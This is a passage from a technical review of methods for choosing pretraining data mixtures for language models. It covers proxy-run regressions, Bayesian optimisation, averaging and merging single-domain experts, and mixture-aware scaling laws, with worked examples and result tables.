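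The polynomial has the advantage that its coefficients can be inspected directly. The four largest interactions all involve Pile-CC. The largest, −2.62 with arXiv papers, makes the predicted loss for an equal mix of the two 0.66 lower than the average of their separate predictions. Mao and Du interpret this as complementarity, with scientific papers becoming useful when combined with web text.

Diminishing returns from web text are a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. If Pile-CC had the same coefficient $-\gamma$ with every other domain, its interactions would add up to $-\gamma h(1-h)$, where $h$ is Pile-CC's share of the mixture. This expression describes diminishing returns without any special relationship between Pile-CC and another domain. The seven strongest coefficients are all between −1.78 and −2.62, so diminishing returns could account for much of their size.

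### Where to place the runs

Random sampling is convenient, but some mixtures are more informative than others. For a first-order formula, *LinMix* restates the classical result that the best design trains each run on a single domain, with the same number of runs for every domain. The estimates for different domains are then uncorrelated and equally precise. However, single-domain runs give no information about interactions, because the product of any two domains' shares is zero.

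Mao and Du looked for designs that work for both the first-order and the second-order formula. They judged designs by the average variance of the predictions over the whole simplex. The best designs consisted mostly of runs on a single domain or on two domains in equal shares. With 512 runs, random Dirichlet designs had about 13 times the average variance of the optimal design.

The saving in runs was much smaller. In simulations, the optimal designs needed roughly 350 runs to rank the 64 large-model mixtures as well as RegMix's design did with 512. The simulations used the fitted polynomial as the true loss, which favours a design made for that polynomial. If the real loss has thresholds or more complicated interactions, runs at only three levels of each share could miss them.

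In the Olmix study, Chen and colleagues used real training runs to compare sparse designs, in which shares below 5% become zero, with dense designs, in which every domain has a positive share. Sparse designs led to better mixtures of 24 web topics, while dense designs worked better for combining whole sources such as web pages, code and scientific papers. A likely reason is that some web topics are best left out, which a regression can only learn from runs without them. By contrast, the developers had already selected the whole sources for their usefulness.

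The final loss also depended on where the random mixtures were centred. It was 0.765 bits per byte when they were centred on the natural proportions, 0.763 when they were centred on a mixture already known to be good, and 0.797 when they were centred on a deliberately poor one.

### How many runs and which regressor

Chen and colleagues tested how many runs are enough by repeating the whole procedure with 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains, using the exponential law as the regressor. The number of runs required grew in proportion to the number of domains, although earlier work had assumed quadratic growth. They recommend at least $3(k+1)$ runs for $k$ domains, which is 75 for 24 domains and 195 for 64. The exponential law did badly after ten runs on the seven SlimPajama domains, for which the recommended minimum is 24.

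The best regressor depended on the number of runs. With 24 web topics, an adapted version of BiMix predicted best after 25 runs, and the exponential law was consistently best from 75 runs upward. LightGBM still fitted poorly at 118 runs, the largest number in this comparison. This is compatible with RegMix, which had 30 runs per domain, because 118 runs for 24 domains is only about five per domain. The exponential law assumes that loss changes smoothly with the domain shares, whereas LightGBM's trees have to learn this from the runs.

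Accuracy depends on more than the number of runs per domain. Liu and colleagues also tried 100 domains, each made up of pages from one website, with 1,000 runs. LightGBM's rank correlation on new mixtures was above 0.98 for models of both 1 million and 60 million parameters. The Olmix regressions had a harder target because they predicted performance on 52 separate tasks.

### Choosing the next run

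RegMix fixes all its mixtures in advance, so the runs can proceed in parallel, but many of them test clearly poor mixtures. Bayesian optimisation instead uses the results so far to choose the next mixture. It needs a regressor that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, usually a Gaussian process.

A Gaussian process treats the unknown losses as jointly normal random variables, with a higher correlation for mixtures that are closer together. A common choice for the correlation between mixtures $h$ and $h'$ is

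$$\rho(h,h') = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|h-h'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\Big)$$

where $\ell$ determines how quickly the correlation falls with distance. Suppose that before any runs, the expected loss is 2.60 everywhere with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that the first run gives 2.50. For a mixture with a correlation of 0.8 to the first, the prediction moves 80% of the way, to 2.52, and the standard deviation falls to 0.06. For a distant mixture with a correlation of 0.1, the prediction is 2.59 and the standard deviation remains close to 0.10.

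The next run is often the one with the highest expected improvement, $\mathbb{E}[\max(L^* - L(h), 0)]$, where $L^*$ is the lowest loss so far. In the example, expected improvement is 0.015 for the nearby mixture and 0.010 for the distant one, so the nearby mixture is next. The distant mixture has a higher predicted loss, but its greater uncertainty raises its expected improvement. If its run took half as much computation as the nearby mixture's, its expected improvement per unit of computation would be 0.020, compared with 0.015 for the nearby mixture, and it would be next instead.

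Yen, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixture Optimization*, apply this rule to model size and training length as well as the mixture. Their method, MFMS-GP, multiplies three correlations, one each for the mixture shares, model size and number of training steps, so a run with a small model also provides information about larger ones. For each new run, the method chooses the combination of mixture, model size and training length with the highest expected improvement per unit of computation.

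Evidence that small runs help comes from 472 models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters. A small neural network fitted to half of the 1-billion-parameter runs predicted the losses of the other half with an $R^2$ of 0.66 to 0.86, depending on the domain. Adding runs of 700-million-parameter models raised the $R^2$ to between 0.92 and 0.99. Adding even smaller models did not improve it further.

MFMS-GP found the best configuration 2.6 to 3.3 times as fast as random search and an established optimisation method. Those two methods could only use models of the target size, so the speed-up mostly reflects the value of small runs. Yen and colleagues measured it on a simulator, a neural network fitted to their runs, because training a new language model at every step would have taken too much computation. The speed-up may differ on real training runs, which are noisier than the simulator.

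*ADMIRE-BayesOpt* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method on The Pile and on fine-tuning language models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters. The search began almost entirely with small models, then combined several sizes and finished mostly with the largest. In the largest experiments, it found the best mixture with a speed-up of over 500% relative to RegMix. The average scores plotted for the 7-billion-parameter model range only from about 0.589 to 0.594, so the method mainly made the search faster and improved the model only slightly.

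The Olmix comparison of regressors also included a Gaussian process, which did worse than the exponential law when there were enough runs. That test used a fixed set of random mixtures, so it gives little evidence of how well a Gaussian process would do if it were used to select the mixtures. The number of domains is a more general limitation. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues describe typical applications of Bayesian optimisation as having up to 20 inputs, while the Olmo team ended up with 64 domains.

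### When the set of domains changes

A fitted regression doesn't cover a domain added later, but the developer may not need to start again. They can keep the old runs, treat the new domain's share in them as zero, and add some runs that include it. The combined set will then contain many mixtures without the new domain. Old runs that used a domain since removed or revised are no longer usable.

Chen and colleagues propose keeping the unchanged domains in their old proportions relative to each other. Their method treats these domains as a single combined domain and fits a regression using only the combined domain's total share and the shares of the changed domains. For example, suppose the old mixture was 25%, 25% and 50%, and new runs suggest giving 60% to an added domain. The old domains share the remaining 40% in their previous proportions, so the new mixture is 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

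They tested this across the five changes that led to the Olmo team's 64 domains. The table shows the total number of proxy runs and the improvement over training on the natural proportions.

| Method | Proxy runs | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Start again after each change | 832 | 12.2% |
| Keep the old proportions | 216 | 11.6% |
| Keep most of the old proportions | 272 | 12.0% |
| Keep the old runs | 268 | 11.4% |

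Starting over with a budget similar to those of the last three gave only 10.8%. Keeping the old proportions works less well when new and old domains affect the same tasks. For instance, after the team added code, the best share of web pages about software development changed considerably. Refitting that topic along with the code reduced the loss, so the third method keeps most, but not all, of the old proportions. Chen and colleagues offer no automatic way to decide which domains to refit.

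### Where the fitted surface misleads

Dirichlet sampling around the natural proportions leaves large parts of the simplex almost empty. With $\alpha_0 = 1$, a domain that makes up 0.3% of the data has a share above 5% in only about five of 512 runs. Above a domain's highest share in the fitting runs, there is no data to fit, so predictions depend on how the regressor extrapolates. A linear formula continues its slope, LightGBM's response to the domain's share stays flat, and a Gaussian process returns to its prior mean with high uncertainty.

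A linear regression extends the effect of adding a little of a rare domain to any share of that domain, which probably explains a result in RegMix. In its linear regression, philosophy papers appeared to reduce the loss on every other domain, which Liu and colleagues present as counterintuitive. These papers have a weight of only 0.3% in The Pile, so their coefficient largely reflects the effect of small additions. The mixture that LightGBM recommended contained practically none of them. In Mao and Du's polynomial, the five lowest single-domain coefficients likewise belong to five of the six smallest domains. Taken literally, these coefficients predict that training on corporate emails alone gives a lower loss on web text than training on web text alone.

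Searching for the lowest predicted loss makes prediction errors worse because it favours mixtures whose loss the regressor underestimates. If 10,000 candidates have the same true loss and independent prediction errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the lowest prediction will be about 0.04 too low. In practice, errors for neighbouring mixtures are correlated, which reduces the effect, but a flexible regressor can have much larger errors in thinly sampled regions.

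RegMix's averaging of the best 100 mixtures gives some protection. If the true loss is convex in the shares, the averaged mixture's loss is no higher than the average loss of the 100. Olmix adds $0.05\,\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,h_0)$ to the predicted loss to penalize mixtures that differ from the natural mixture $h_0$. This penalty helped with the exponential law, but with the adapted BiMix formula it raised the final loss from 0.777 to 0.790 bits per byte, while a random search over candidate mixtures gave 0.768. The right protection therefore depends on the regressor, and finding it takes further full-size runs.

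More proxy runs would reduce all these errors, but a regressor can also use information beyond the shares. In *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues added predictions from models each trained on a single domain and got significantly better results than regressions on the shares alone.

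## Combining models trained on single domains to imitate training on a mixture

A regression needs a separate training run for every mixture it is fitted to. Another approach is to train one model, called an expert, on each domain, then combine the experts to estimate how a model trained on any mixture of those domains would perform, without further training. Seven domains need seven runs, however many mixtures the developer wants to compare. Adding an eighth domain takes one more run, and the old experts remain usable.

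### Averaging the experts' predictions

Belenki and colleagues call their version Mixture of Data Experts. They run each expert once on the validation set and store the probability it gives to each actual next token. For a mixture $h$, they average these probabilities with the shares as weights and compute the loss of the average:

$$\hat L(h) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln\Big(\sum_i h_i\, p_{i,t}\Big)$$

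Here $p_{i,t}$ is the probability that expert $i$ gives to token $t$, and $T$ is the number of validation tokens. Evaluating a new mixture takes only a weighted sum and a logarithm per token, so a CPU can do it without running any network.

For example, a validation set might have two tokens. Expert A gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, and expert B gives them 0.2 and 0.4. Each expert alone has a loss of 1.26. Averaging their probabilities with equal weights gives 0.5 and 0.25 and a loss of 1.04, the lowest that any weighted average of the two can reach.

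The averaged probability is linear in the shares and the negative logarithm is convex, so $\hat L$ is convex. Unlike the exponential law for a single domain, it can have its minimum at a mixture that includes every domain, as in this example.

*MixMin* (Thudi, Rovers and colleagues, 2025) uses this convexity to find the best mixture directly. Its search starts from equal shares. At each step, it computes the average ratio $r_i$ of each expert's probability to the mixture's. It then multiplies each share by $e^{\eta r_i}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the shares to sum to one. Experts that predict the validation data better than the current mixture gain weight. In the example, both ratios average 1 at equal shares, so the search stays there.

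### When the average is exact

Suppose each expert has learned its domain perfectly. Domain $i$ produces the preceding text $x$ with probability $D_i(x)$ and follows it with token $y$ with probability $D_i(y|x)$. The mixture then produces $x$ and $y$ together with probability $\sum_i h_i D_i(x) D_i(y|x)$. Dividing by the probability of $x$ gives the best possible prediction for the mixture:

$$P_h(y|x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, D_i(y|x), \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{h_i D_i(x)}{\sum_j h_j D_j(x)}$$

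The weight $w_i(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ came from domain $i$. It equals the share $h_i$ for every $x$ only if each input is equally frequent in all domains. Constant weights are therefore correct for domains that differ only in what follows a given input, but most domains also differ in the inputs themselves.

The error can be large when the input reveals its domain. Suppose every text in domain 1 starts with a French question and continues with "oui", while every text in domain 2 starts with an English question and continues with "yes". Whatever the question, each expert gives its own domain's answer a probability of 99% and the other answer 1%. A model trained on both domains can learn to use the question's language to give the right answer a probability of 99%, for a loss of 0.01. Averaging the experts with equal shares gives the right answer a probability of only 50%, for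 a loss of 0.69. With shares of 90% and 10%, the predicted loss on a validation set with equal numbers of both questions rises to 1.17. The real model's loss would still be about 0.01 if it saw enough examples of each language, so averaging predicts a large difference between two mixtures that are about equally good.

Thudi and colleagues avoid this problem in theory by treating a whole text as the output, with no input before it. If the experts are perfect, the probability of a text under the mixture is then exactly $\sum_i h_i P_i(\text{text})$. Averaging whole-text probabilities this way is equivalent to using the correct weights $w_i(x)$ at every token.

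However, the exact formula also shows how much perfect experts differ from real models. The sum is at least $h_i P_i(\text{text})$, so the total loss on any text exceeds expert $i$'s loss by at most $\ln(1/h_i)$. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a share of 1%, the excess is less than 0.005 per token. The shares would therefore hardly affect a perfect learner as long as none was zero. They affect real models because real models have limited data and capacity, while the derivation assumes unlimited amounts of both.

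### Accuracy and use in a regression

Imperfect experts can still rank mixtures well. Belenki and colleagues trained models with 280 million parameters on mixtures of the seven SlimPajama domains and predicted the average loss of 48 new mixtures. They also gave several regressors the experts' averaged losses as inputs alongside the domain shares. Each regression with these inputs used 25 training runs, including the seven that produced the experts.

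| Estimator | Training runs | Mean squared error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged experts alone | 7 | 0.0281 | 0.91 |
| Exponential law | 25 | 0.0030 | 0.92 |
| Linear formula | 25 | 0.0164 | 0.23 |
| Linear formula with expert losses | 25 | 0.0005 | 0.98 |
| Decision trees | 25 | 0.0024 | 0.92 |
| Decision trees with expert losses | 25 | 0.0014 | 0.95 |
| Gaussian process | 25 | 0.0046 | 0.86 |
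| Gaussian process with expert losses | 25 | 0.0005 | 0.98 |

The experts alone ranked the mixtures about as well as the exponential law with fewer than a third of the runs. But their squared error was more than twice that of predicting the same average loss for every mixture (0.0115). A regression can correct the level of the predicted losses while keeping their mostly correct order, which probably explains why even a linear formula became so accurate once it included the expert losses.

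The ranking errors still mattered when Belenki and colleagues chose a mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model. The mixture chosen using the experts alone gave an average perplexity of 8.11 on the SlimPajama domains, slightly worse than the 8.09 from equal shares. The one chosen using the Gaussian process with expert losses gave 8.04. The experts did better when the goal was to predict text from question-answering tasks, where the candidate mixtures differed more. Their mixture gave a perplexity of 20.4, compared with 22.9 for equal shares and 20.8 for the natural proportions.

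Thudi and colleagues tested much weaker experts. Each of their seven experts had 160 million parameters and trained on about 4.6 million tokens, so training all seven took 1% of the computation of one full run. The resulting mixtures lowered the loss of a 410-million-parameter model by 1% to 5% on four validation sets. Using up to 100 times as much computation for the experts barely improved the mixtures. RegMix did worse with the same 1% of computation, but that was enough for only seven short runs, well below the 24 that the Olmix study recommends for seven domains.

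In a second experiment, the task was to predict the results of laboratory tests on molecules using data from other tests. A model retrained on the chosen mixture performed considerably better than the weighted average of the experts. The average was therefore a poor imitation of the retrained model, although it led to a useful mixture.

### Averaging the experts' parameters

A developer can also average the parameters of the experts, which produces a single model. If $\Theta_0$ is a common starting model and $\Theta_i$ is the same model after further training on domain $i$, the merged model for mixture $h$ is

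$$\Theta_h = \Theta_0 + \sum_i h_i(\Theta_i - \Theta_0)$$

Evaluating a mixture by merging models requires running the merged model, but that model can write text and solve tasks, so the developer can measure more than loss.

Averaging the parameters of expert models requires that they share a starting model. Models trained from scratch can store the same ability in different parameters, and averaging those parameters can destroy it. When Belenki and colleagues merged experts trained from scratch, the merged models' losses had a rank correlation of −0.14 with the losses of models trained on the mixtures. Averaging the same experts' predictions instead gave a correlation of 0.95.

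Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, compare merging with real mixture training mathematically. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of domain $i$'s loss at the starting model and $H_i$ its curvature, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. After $T$ small steps of size $\eta$, the two methods agree to first order. Their second-order difference can be rearranged as

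$$\Theta_{\text{mixture}} - \Theta_{\text{merged}} \approx -\frac{(\eta T)^2}{2}\sum_{i<j} h_i h_j\,(H_i - H_j)(g_i - g_j)$$

The difference between the merged model and a model trained on the mixture vanishes if the domains have the same gradient or the same curvature. Otherwise it grows with the square of the training length, so merging should work best when the further training is short.

*Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging* (Na, Magnusson and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of merging for this purpose. The models shared 42 billion tokens of initial training, and each then trained for 1 billion tokens on one part of either Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers. On nine outside validation sets, the perplexity of models merged from two or three parts correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 with the perplexity of models trained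 on the combined data. Comparing all 231 pairs of scientific fields this way takes 640 GPU hours, instead of the 2,688 needed to train a model on every pair. Na and colleagues tested only which datasets to include and left varying their shares to later work.

Tao, Vinken and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to fine-tuning in *Merge to Mix*. With seven datasets, seven runs are enough to evaluate all 127 possible combinations. They too report a strong positive correlation between the performance of merged models and that of models fine-tuned on the combined data.

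Two studies from 2026 extend merging to continuous domain shares and check it against benchmark scores. In *Decouple Searching from Training*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 96 models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures, using 50 billion tokens for each. They then tried to predict how these models ranked, using either merged experts or shorter training runs on mixtures. Each correlation in the table is the average of separate correlations for general language tasks, code and mathematics.

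| Method | Total training tokens | Rank correlation, all mixtures | Rank correlation, best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 merged experts, 30 billion tokens each | 211 billion | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 112 mixture runs, 2 billion tokens each | 224 billion | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 112 mixture runs, 12 billion tokens each | 1,344 billion | 0.82 | 0.57 |

Merging was as accurate as mixture training that used more than six times as many tokens. It was less useful for choosing among the best mixtures, and on general language tasks the correlation within the best quarter was zero. Each expert's data also had to be half general text, so the merged models can only imitate mixtures with at least 50% general text. Without the general text, the correlation over all mixtures, averaged over three expert training lengths, fell from 0.79 to 0.65.

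Wang and colleagues used a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, of which about 1.4 billion are active for each token. They trained four experts on 5 billion tokens each and compared the predictions with results from full training runs on 12 mixtures. The rank correlation was 0.92 overall and between 0.72 and 0.98 for individual groups of tasks, though these figures are quite uncertain with only 12 mixtures. Training the experts took 20 billion tokens in total, compared with 2 trillion for ten rounds of manual tuning. The mixture chosen by merging scored 58.4 on average and the manually tuned one 57.9, so the main benefit was the hundredfold reduction in training tokens.

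Merged models can also score higher than models trained on a mixture. In *OptiMer*, Song and Utiyama (2026) continued training a 27-billion-parameter model on Japanese, Chinese, mathematics and code. Across three combinations of these datasets, merged models with optimised weights averaged 69.7 to 70.4, while models trained on equal shares averaged 63.7 to 67.9. When they converted the merging weights into data shares and retrained, the new models scored 0.2 to 5.0 points higher than the equal-share models, but lower than the merged models. The comparison favours merging somewhat, because the search for merging weights also adjusted how much of an instruction-tuned model to add, while the mixture-trained models used a fixed amount. Still, a merged model's score can be a poor estimate of the score after retraining, even when its weights produce a better mixture than equal shares.

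### What separate training leaves out

Some skills may require training on several domains. Suppose one domain teaches French, another teaches arithmetic in English, and the validation set contains arithmetic problems in French. The expert trained on French can't do the arithmetic, and the other expert can't read the question. The average of their probabilities is never higher than the larger of the two, so averaging predictions cannot show that a model trained on both domains might solve the problem. A merged model doesn't have this limit, but each of its experts was trained on only one domain and so could not learn to combine the two skills. None of these studies tests such a case directly.

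Separate training also removes the competition for capacity that Dai and Zheng describe, because each expert can use its whole network for one domain.

Training length causes a further mismatch. In a run of 100 billion tokens, a domain with a 1% share contributes 1 billion tokens, but its expert trains for the same length whatever share the developer is considering. Unequal lengths can also disrupt merging. When Na and colleagues merged two models that had trained for different lengths on fields of different sizes, the correlation with real training was 0.79. The correlation rose to 0.98 when they divided the fields into units of similar size, trained an expert on each unit for the same length, and averaged the experts first within fields and then between them.

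Li and colleagues tested how well merging imitates training on a mixture as training gets longer. They merged a mathematics expert and a code expert in four proportions and compared the merged models with models trained on the same mixtures. After 2 billion tokens, the merged models' scores were on average 104% of the mixture-trained models' scores in mathematics and 97% in code. After 50 billion tokens, these figures had fallen to 79% and 75%. The table shows the scores at 50 billion tokens, with the average of the two subjects added.

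| Share of mathematics | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the mixture: mathematics | 11.8 | 17.4 | 19.7 | 22.1 |
| Trained on the mixture: code | 33.0 | 33.1 | 30.7 | 27.4 |
| Trained on the mixture: average | 22.4 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| Merged: mathematics | 8.5 | 11.9 | 15.7 | 20.9 |
| Merged: code | 33.2 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 14.3 |
| Merged: average | 20.8 | 18.7 | 18.4 | 17.6 |

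As the share of code fell, the trained models lost little of their coding ability, but the merged models lost more than half of theirs. The lack of competition between domains should have the opposite effect, because merging experts that never shared a network should make mixtures look better than they are. The pattern is closer to the French and English example, where a trained model learns both domains but a fixed average weakens each of them.

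A developer who used the merged models to find the highest average score would pick 20% mathematics, but that mixture gives the worst result of the four in real training. After 2 billion tokens, merging and real training rank the four mixtures in the same order. Separate rank correlations for mathematics and code would not reveal the problem, because merging ranks the mixtures almost correctly within each subject and its error is in the trade-off between them. Li and colleagues select mixtures by their average rank across subjects, which makes the choice less sensitive to errors in the size of the scores. Training the experts for less time does not fully solve the problem either. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, merging experts trained on 2 billion tokens gave a rank correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.81 at 30 billion, probably because the experts learned too little mathematics and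 code in the shorter runs.

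## Extending predictions to larger models and more data

Most of the estimators described so far predict losses at the scale of the training runs they were fitted to. To use one for a larger model, a developer has to assume that the mixtures rank in the same order at the larger scale. The alternative is to predict the larger model's loss directly, which requires a formula for how a mixture's effect changes with the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$.

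### Extrapolating each mixture on its own

Ye and colleagues carried their exponential law to larger scales with three nested fits. They train small models of several sizes on each of 20 mixtures. For every run, they fit a power law to the loss at successive training steps $S$,

$$L(S) = E_1 + \frac{B}{S^{\beta}}$$

and extend the curve to the number of steps planned for the target model. Each mixture then has a predicted final loss at each small size. A second power law, $L(N) = E_2 + A/N^{\alpha}$, extends these predictions to the target size. Finally, they fit the exponential law to the predicted losses as if they were measurements and search it for the best mixture. They separated steps from size because fitting the full Chinchilla formula, with both variables at once, proved unstable.

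The target model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens from RedPajama, an open collection of web pages, books, code and other text. The validation data came from The Pile. The small models had 70, 160, 305 and 410 million parameters and trained for 30,000 steps, compared with 100,000 for the target. The mixture chosen this way matched the final loss of RedPajama's default mixture after 73% of the steps. The default mixture would have needed 48% more steps to reach the chosen mixture's final loss. The chosen mixture also had a lower loss than those chosen by DoReMi and by DoGE, a later method that uses proxy models too.

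The 48% figure is an extrapolation, because no one trained the default mixture for that long. It also corresponds to a small difference in loss. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, training a 1-billion-parameter model on 148 billion tokens instead of 100 billion lowers its loss by only about 0.026, or 1%.

The 80 small runs took around five times as much computation as the target run. This is about a quarter of what training on all 20 mixtures at full size would take, but far more than most developers would use to improve a single model of this size. The procedure makes more sense for a much larger target, which requires a longer extrapolation.

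### How errors grow with the distance

Ye and colleagues separately checked the power laws for training steps and model size. Predicting the loss of 70-million-parameter models at 100,000 steps from their first 30,000 steps gave a mean absolute error of 0.02. Predicting the loss of 410-million-parameter models from the three smaller sizes gave an error of 0.003. The second check covers a small increase in model size, whereas the full procedure has to extrapolate from 410 million parameters to 1 billion. The full procedure also fits the size law to losses predicted by the step law, which already contain that law's errors.

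An error of 0.02 is nearly as large as the estimated gain of 0.026, so the method can work only if most of the error is common to all mixtures. The final results suggest that this was the case, because the predicted losses were too low but in the same order as the measured ones. The researchers attribute the low predictions to the step and size laws.

An invented example shows how a size law magnifies an error. A power law with three constants passes exactly through the losses of three models, each twice the size of the last. If the first doubling lowers the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.16, the law predicts that each further doubling will bring 80% of the previous improvement. The lower row of the table shows the effect of a third loss that is 0.02 too low.

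| Parameters | 100M | 200M | 400M | 800M (predicted) | 1.6B (predicted) | Unlimited (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate losses | 3.20 | 3.00 | 2.84 | 2.71 | 2.61 | 2.20 |
| One loss too low | 3.20 | 3.00 | 2.82 | 2.66 | 2.51 | 1.20 |

The error of 0.02 grows to 0.05 after one doubling, 0.10 after two, and 1.00 in the limit.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in real training runs. They fitted scaling laws to independent samples of 128 runs, using models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed closely near the data but gave very different values for $E$, the loss that remains at unlimited scale. When they compared two network designs, the design predicted to do better at larger scale depended on whether they fitted a separate $E$ for each or a single shared one.

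The constant $E$ is the least certain number in the fit, which is a serious difficulty when comparing mixtures. Sharing one $E$ across mixtures would make the comparison more stable, but the penalty for a mismatch between training and validation data may differ between mixtures. If a developer fits a separate $E$ for each mixture, the comparison depends on these uncertain values.

Much of the noise in small runs comes from hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. When Lourie and colleagues tried only four combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Their experiments kept the training data fixed, and they expect research on data to need different techniques,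 so these figures apply to mixtures only by analogy. If poor settings raise the loss of all mixtures equally, the ranking of the mixtures stays the same.

Lourie and colleagues' analysis also indicates which measurement errors affect the prediction most. Once $E$ is subtracted, a power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a simple linear regression gives the weight of each measurement in the prediction. Suppose there are four model sizes, equally spaced on the logarithmic scale, and the target is two steps beyond the largest. From smallest to largest, the weights are −0.8, −0.1, 0.6 and 1.3. An error at the second size has little effect on the prediction, while an error at the largest size grows by 30%. Lourie and colleagues use this kind of calculation to derive a rule for dividing a compute budget among the sizes, but they leave testing it to later work.

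### Equivalent data in AutoScale

The nested procedure fits each mixture separately. With 20 mixtures and four model sizes, it needs 300 fitted constants before the mixing law is fitted. A formula that includes both mixture and scale can share constants between runs.

Kang, Sun and colleagues proposed a formula of this kind in *AutoScale* in 2024. It uses the number of tokens from each domain, $D_i$, in place of the domain's share. When $D_i$ varies and the other amounts stay fixed, the validation loss is

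$$L = \ell_i + \big(D_i^0 + D_i\big)^{-\gamma_i}$$

The constant $D_i^0$ is the equivalent data, the number of tokens from domain $i$ that would be as useful as everything the model learns from the other domains. If it is large, the model needs little data from domain $i$ itself. The exponent $\gamma_i$ describes how quickly the returns diminish, and $\ell_i$ is the loss that more data from the domain cannot remove.

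To find the best amounts for a total budget, AutoScale adds up the power terms of all domains and minimises the sum. At the minimum, one more token must be equally valuable in every domain:

$$\gamma_i \big(D_i^0 + D_i\big)^{-\gamma_i - 1} = \lambda \quad\text{for every } i$$

As the budget grows, the value $\lambda$ of an extra token falls. If it falls by the same factor twice, each total $D_i^0 + D_i$ also grows by its own fixed factor twice. When the equivalent data are negligible, the best amounts at two budgets therefore determine those at a third:

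$$D_i^{(3)} = \frac{\big(D_i^{(2)}\big)^2}{D_i^{(1)}}$$

For example, suppose the best mixture uses 1 billion tokens from each of two domains at the first budget, then 2 billion from the first domain and 1.5 billion from the second at the next budget. The rule then gives 4 billion and 2.25 billion, so the first domain's share rises from 50% to 57% to 64%.

Applying the rule repeatedly moves almost the whole mixture into the domain whose returns diminish most slowly. This long-range prediction is doubtful, partly because the formula keeps $D_i^0$ constant while the data from other domains keep growing. The formula also has no term for model size.

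### The additive and joint laws

Shukor and colleagues start from the Chinchilla formula and ask which of its five constants depend on the mixture. Their additive law makes only the constant term depend on it:

$$L(N,D,h) = E + f(h) + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad f(h) = \frac{1}{\sum_i C_i h_i^{\gamma_i}}$$

Each $C_i$ measures how useful training domain $i$ is for the validation data, and $\gamma_i$ measures how that usefulness changes with the domain's share of the mixture. With $k$ domains, the law has $5 + 2k$ constants for each validation set.

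Subtracting the predictions for two mixtures, $h$ and $h'$, shows what the law implies about scale:

$$L(N,D,h) - L(N,D,h') = f(h) - f(h')$$

Both $N$ and $D$ cancel, so the gap between any two mixtures is the same at every scale. Their ranking never changes, and one mixture is best for all models. The same holds for an average over several validation sets, because a sum of additive laws is additive.

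The joint law lets $A$ and $B$ depend on the mixture too:

$$A^h = \Big(\sum_i C_i^A h_i\Big)^{\gamma^A}, \qquad B^h = \Big(\sum_i C_i^B h_i\Big)^{\gamma^B}$$

This raises the number of constants to $5 + 4k$. The difference between two mixtures is now

$$f(h) - f(h') + \frac{A^h - A^{h'}}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B^h - B^{h'}}{D^{\beta}}$$

and it can change sign. Suppose mixture X has a constant term 0.02 lower than mixture Y's, but a data term 0.03 higher at 10 billion tokens, and their size terms are equal. Y is ahead by 0.01. With $\beta = 0.37$, X's disadvantage in the data term shrinks to 0.013 at 100 billion tokens, which puts X ahead by 0.007. They are level at about 30 billion. If $N$ and $D$ both grow without limit, the last two terms vanish, so the best mixture moves less and less and settles where $f$ is lowest.

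Shukor and colleagues also tried letting both exponents depend on the mixture, as Kang and colleagues had suggested for Hashimoto's formula. The extra constants made little difference to the average error on larger models, which went from 1.30% to 1.21% for language models and from 0.58% to 0.60% for models trained on text and images.

### Accuracy on larger models

For the main language experiment, Shukor and colleagues trained models on the seven SlimPajama domains. They used 60 mixtures at 412 million parameters, 40 each at 834 million and 1.1 billion, and 20 at 1.4 billion, with 4 to 46 billion tokens. They kept the learning rate constant so that a single run could provide losses at many values of $D$. The test runs used four mixtures at 3 billion parameters, with up to 100 billion tokens, and one mixture at 7 billion, with 150 billion tokens. The table gives the mean relative errors,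 which are labeled in the detailed results as errors for the 3-billion-parameter models.

| Validation domain | Additive, fitted runs | Additive, larger models | Joint, fitted runs | Joint, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.29% | 0.31% | 0.24% | 0.34% |
| StackExchange | 0.51% | 0.36% | 0.38% | 0.47% |
| CommonCrawl | 0.29% | 0.58% | 0.24% | 0.90% |
| Books | 0.29% | 0.80% | 0.24% | 1.19% |
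| GitHub | 0.65% | 1.17% | 0.54% | 2.51% |
| ArXiv | 0.50% | 2.09% | 0.39% | 1.62% |
| Wikipedia | 0.92% | 4.45% | 0.57% | 2.09% |

The joint law fits the small runs better in every domain, as expected from a more flexible formula, but it predicts the larger models better in only two of the seven domains. Its average error is lower (1.30% against 1.39%), mostly because of Wikipedia. The results at 7 billion parameters cover only one mixture, so they can't show whether either law ranks mixtures correctly at that size.

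A smaller experiment with four domains of The Pile lets readers separate errors caused by the mixture from errors caused by scale. At a fixed scale of 200 million parameters, Shukor and colleagues fitted the additive formula to 25 mixtures and predicted the results for 59 others. They also fitted both laws to small models and predicted the results for larger ones.

| Prediction | Wikipedia | GitHub | StackExchange | PG-19 (books) |
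|---|---|---|---|---|
| New mixtures, same scale | 0.18% | 0.19% | 0.18% | 0.12% |
| 700M parameters, additive | 0.77% | 1.10% | 0.88% | 0.55% |
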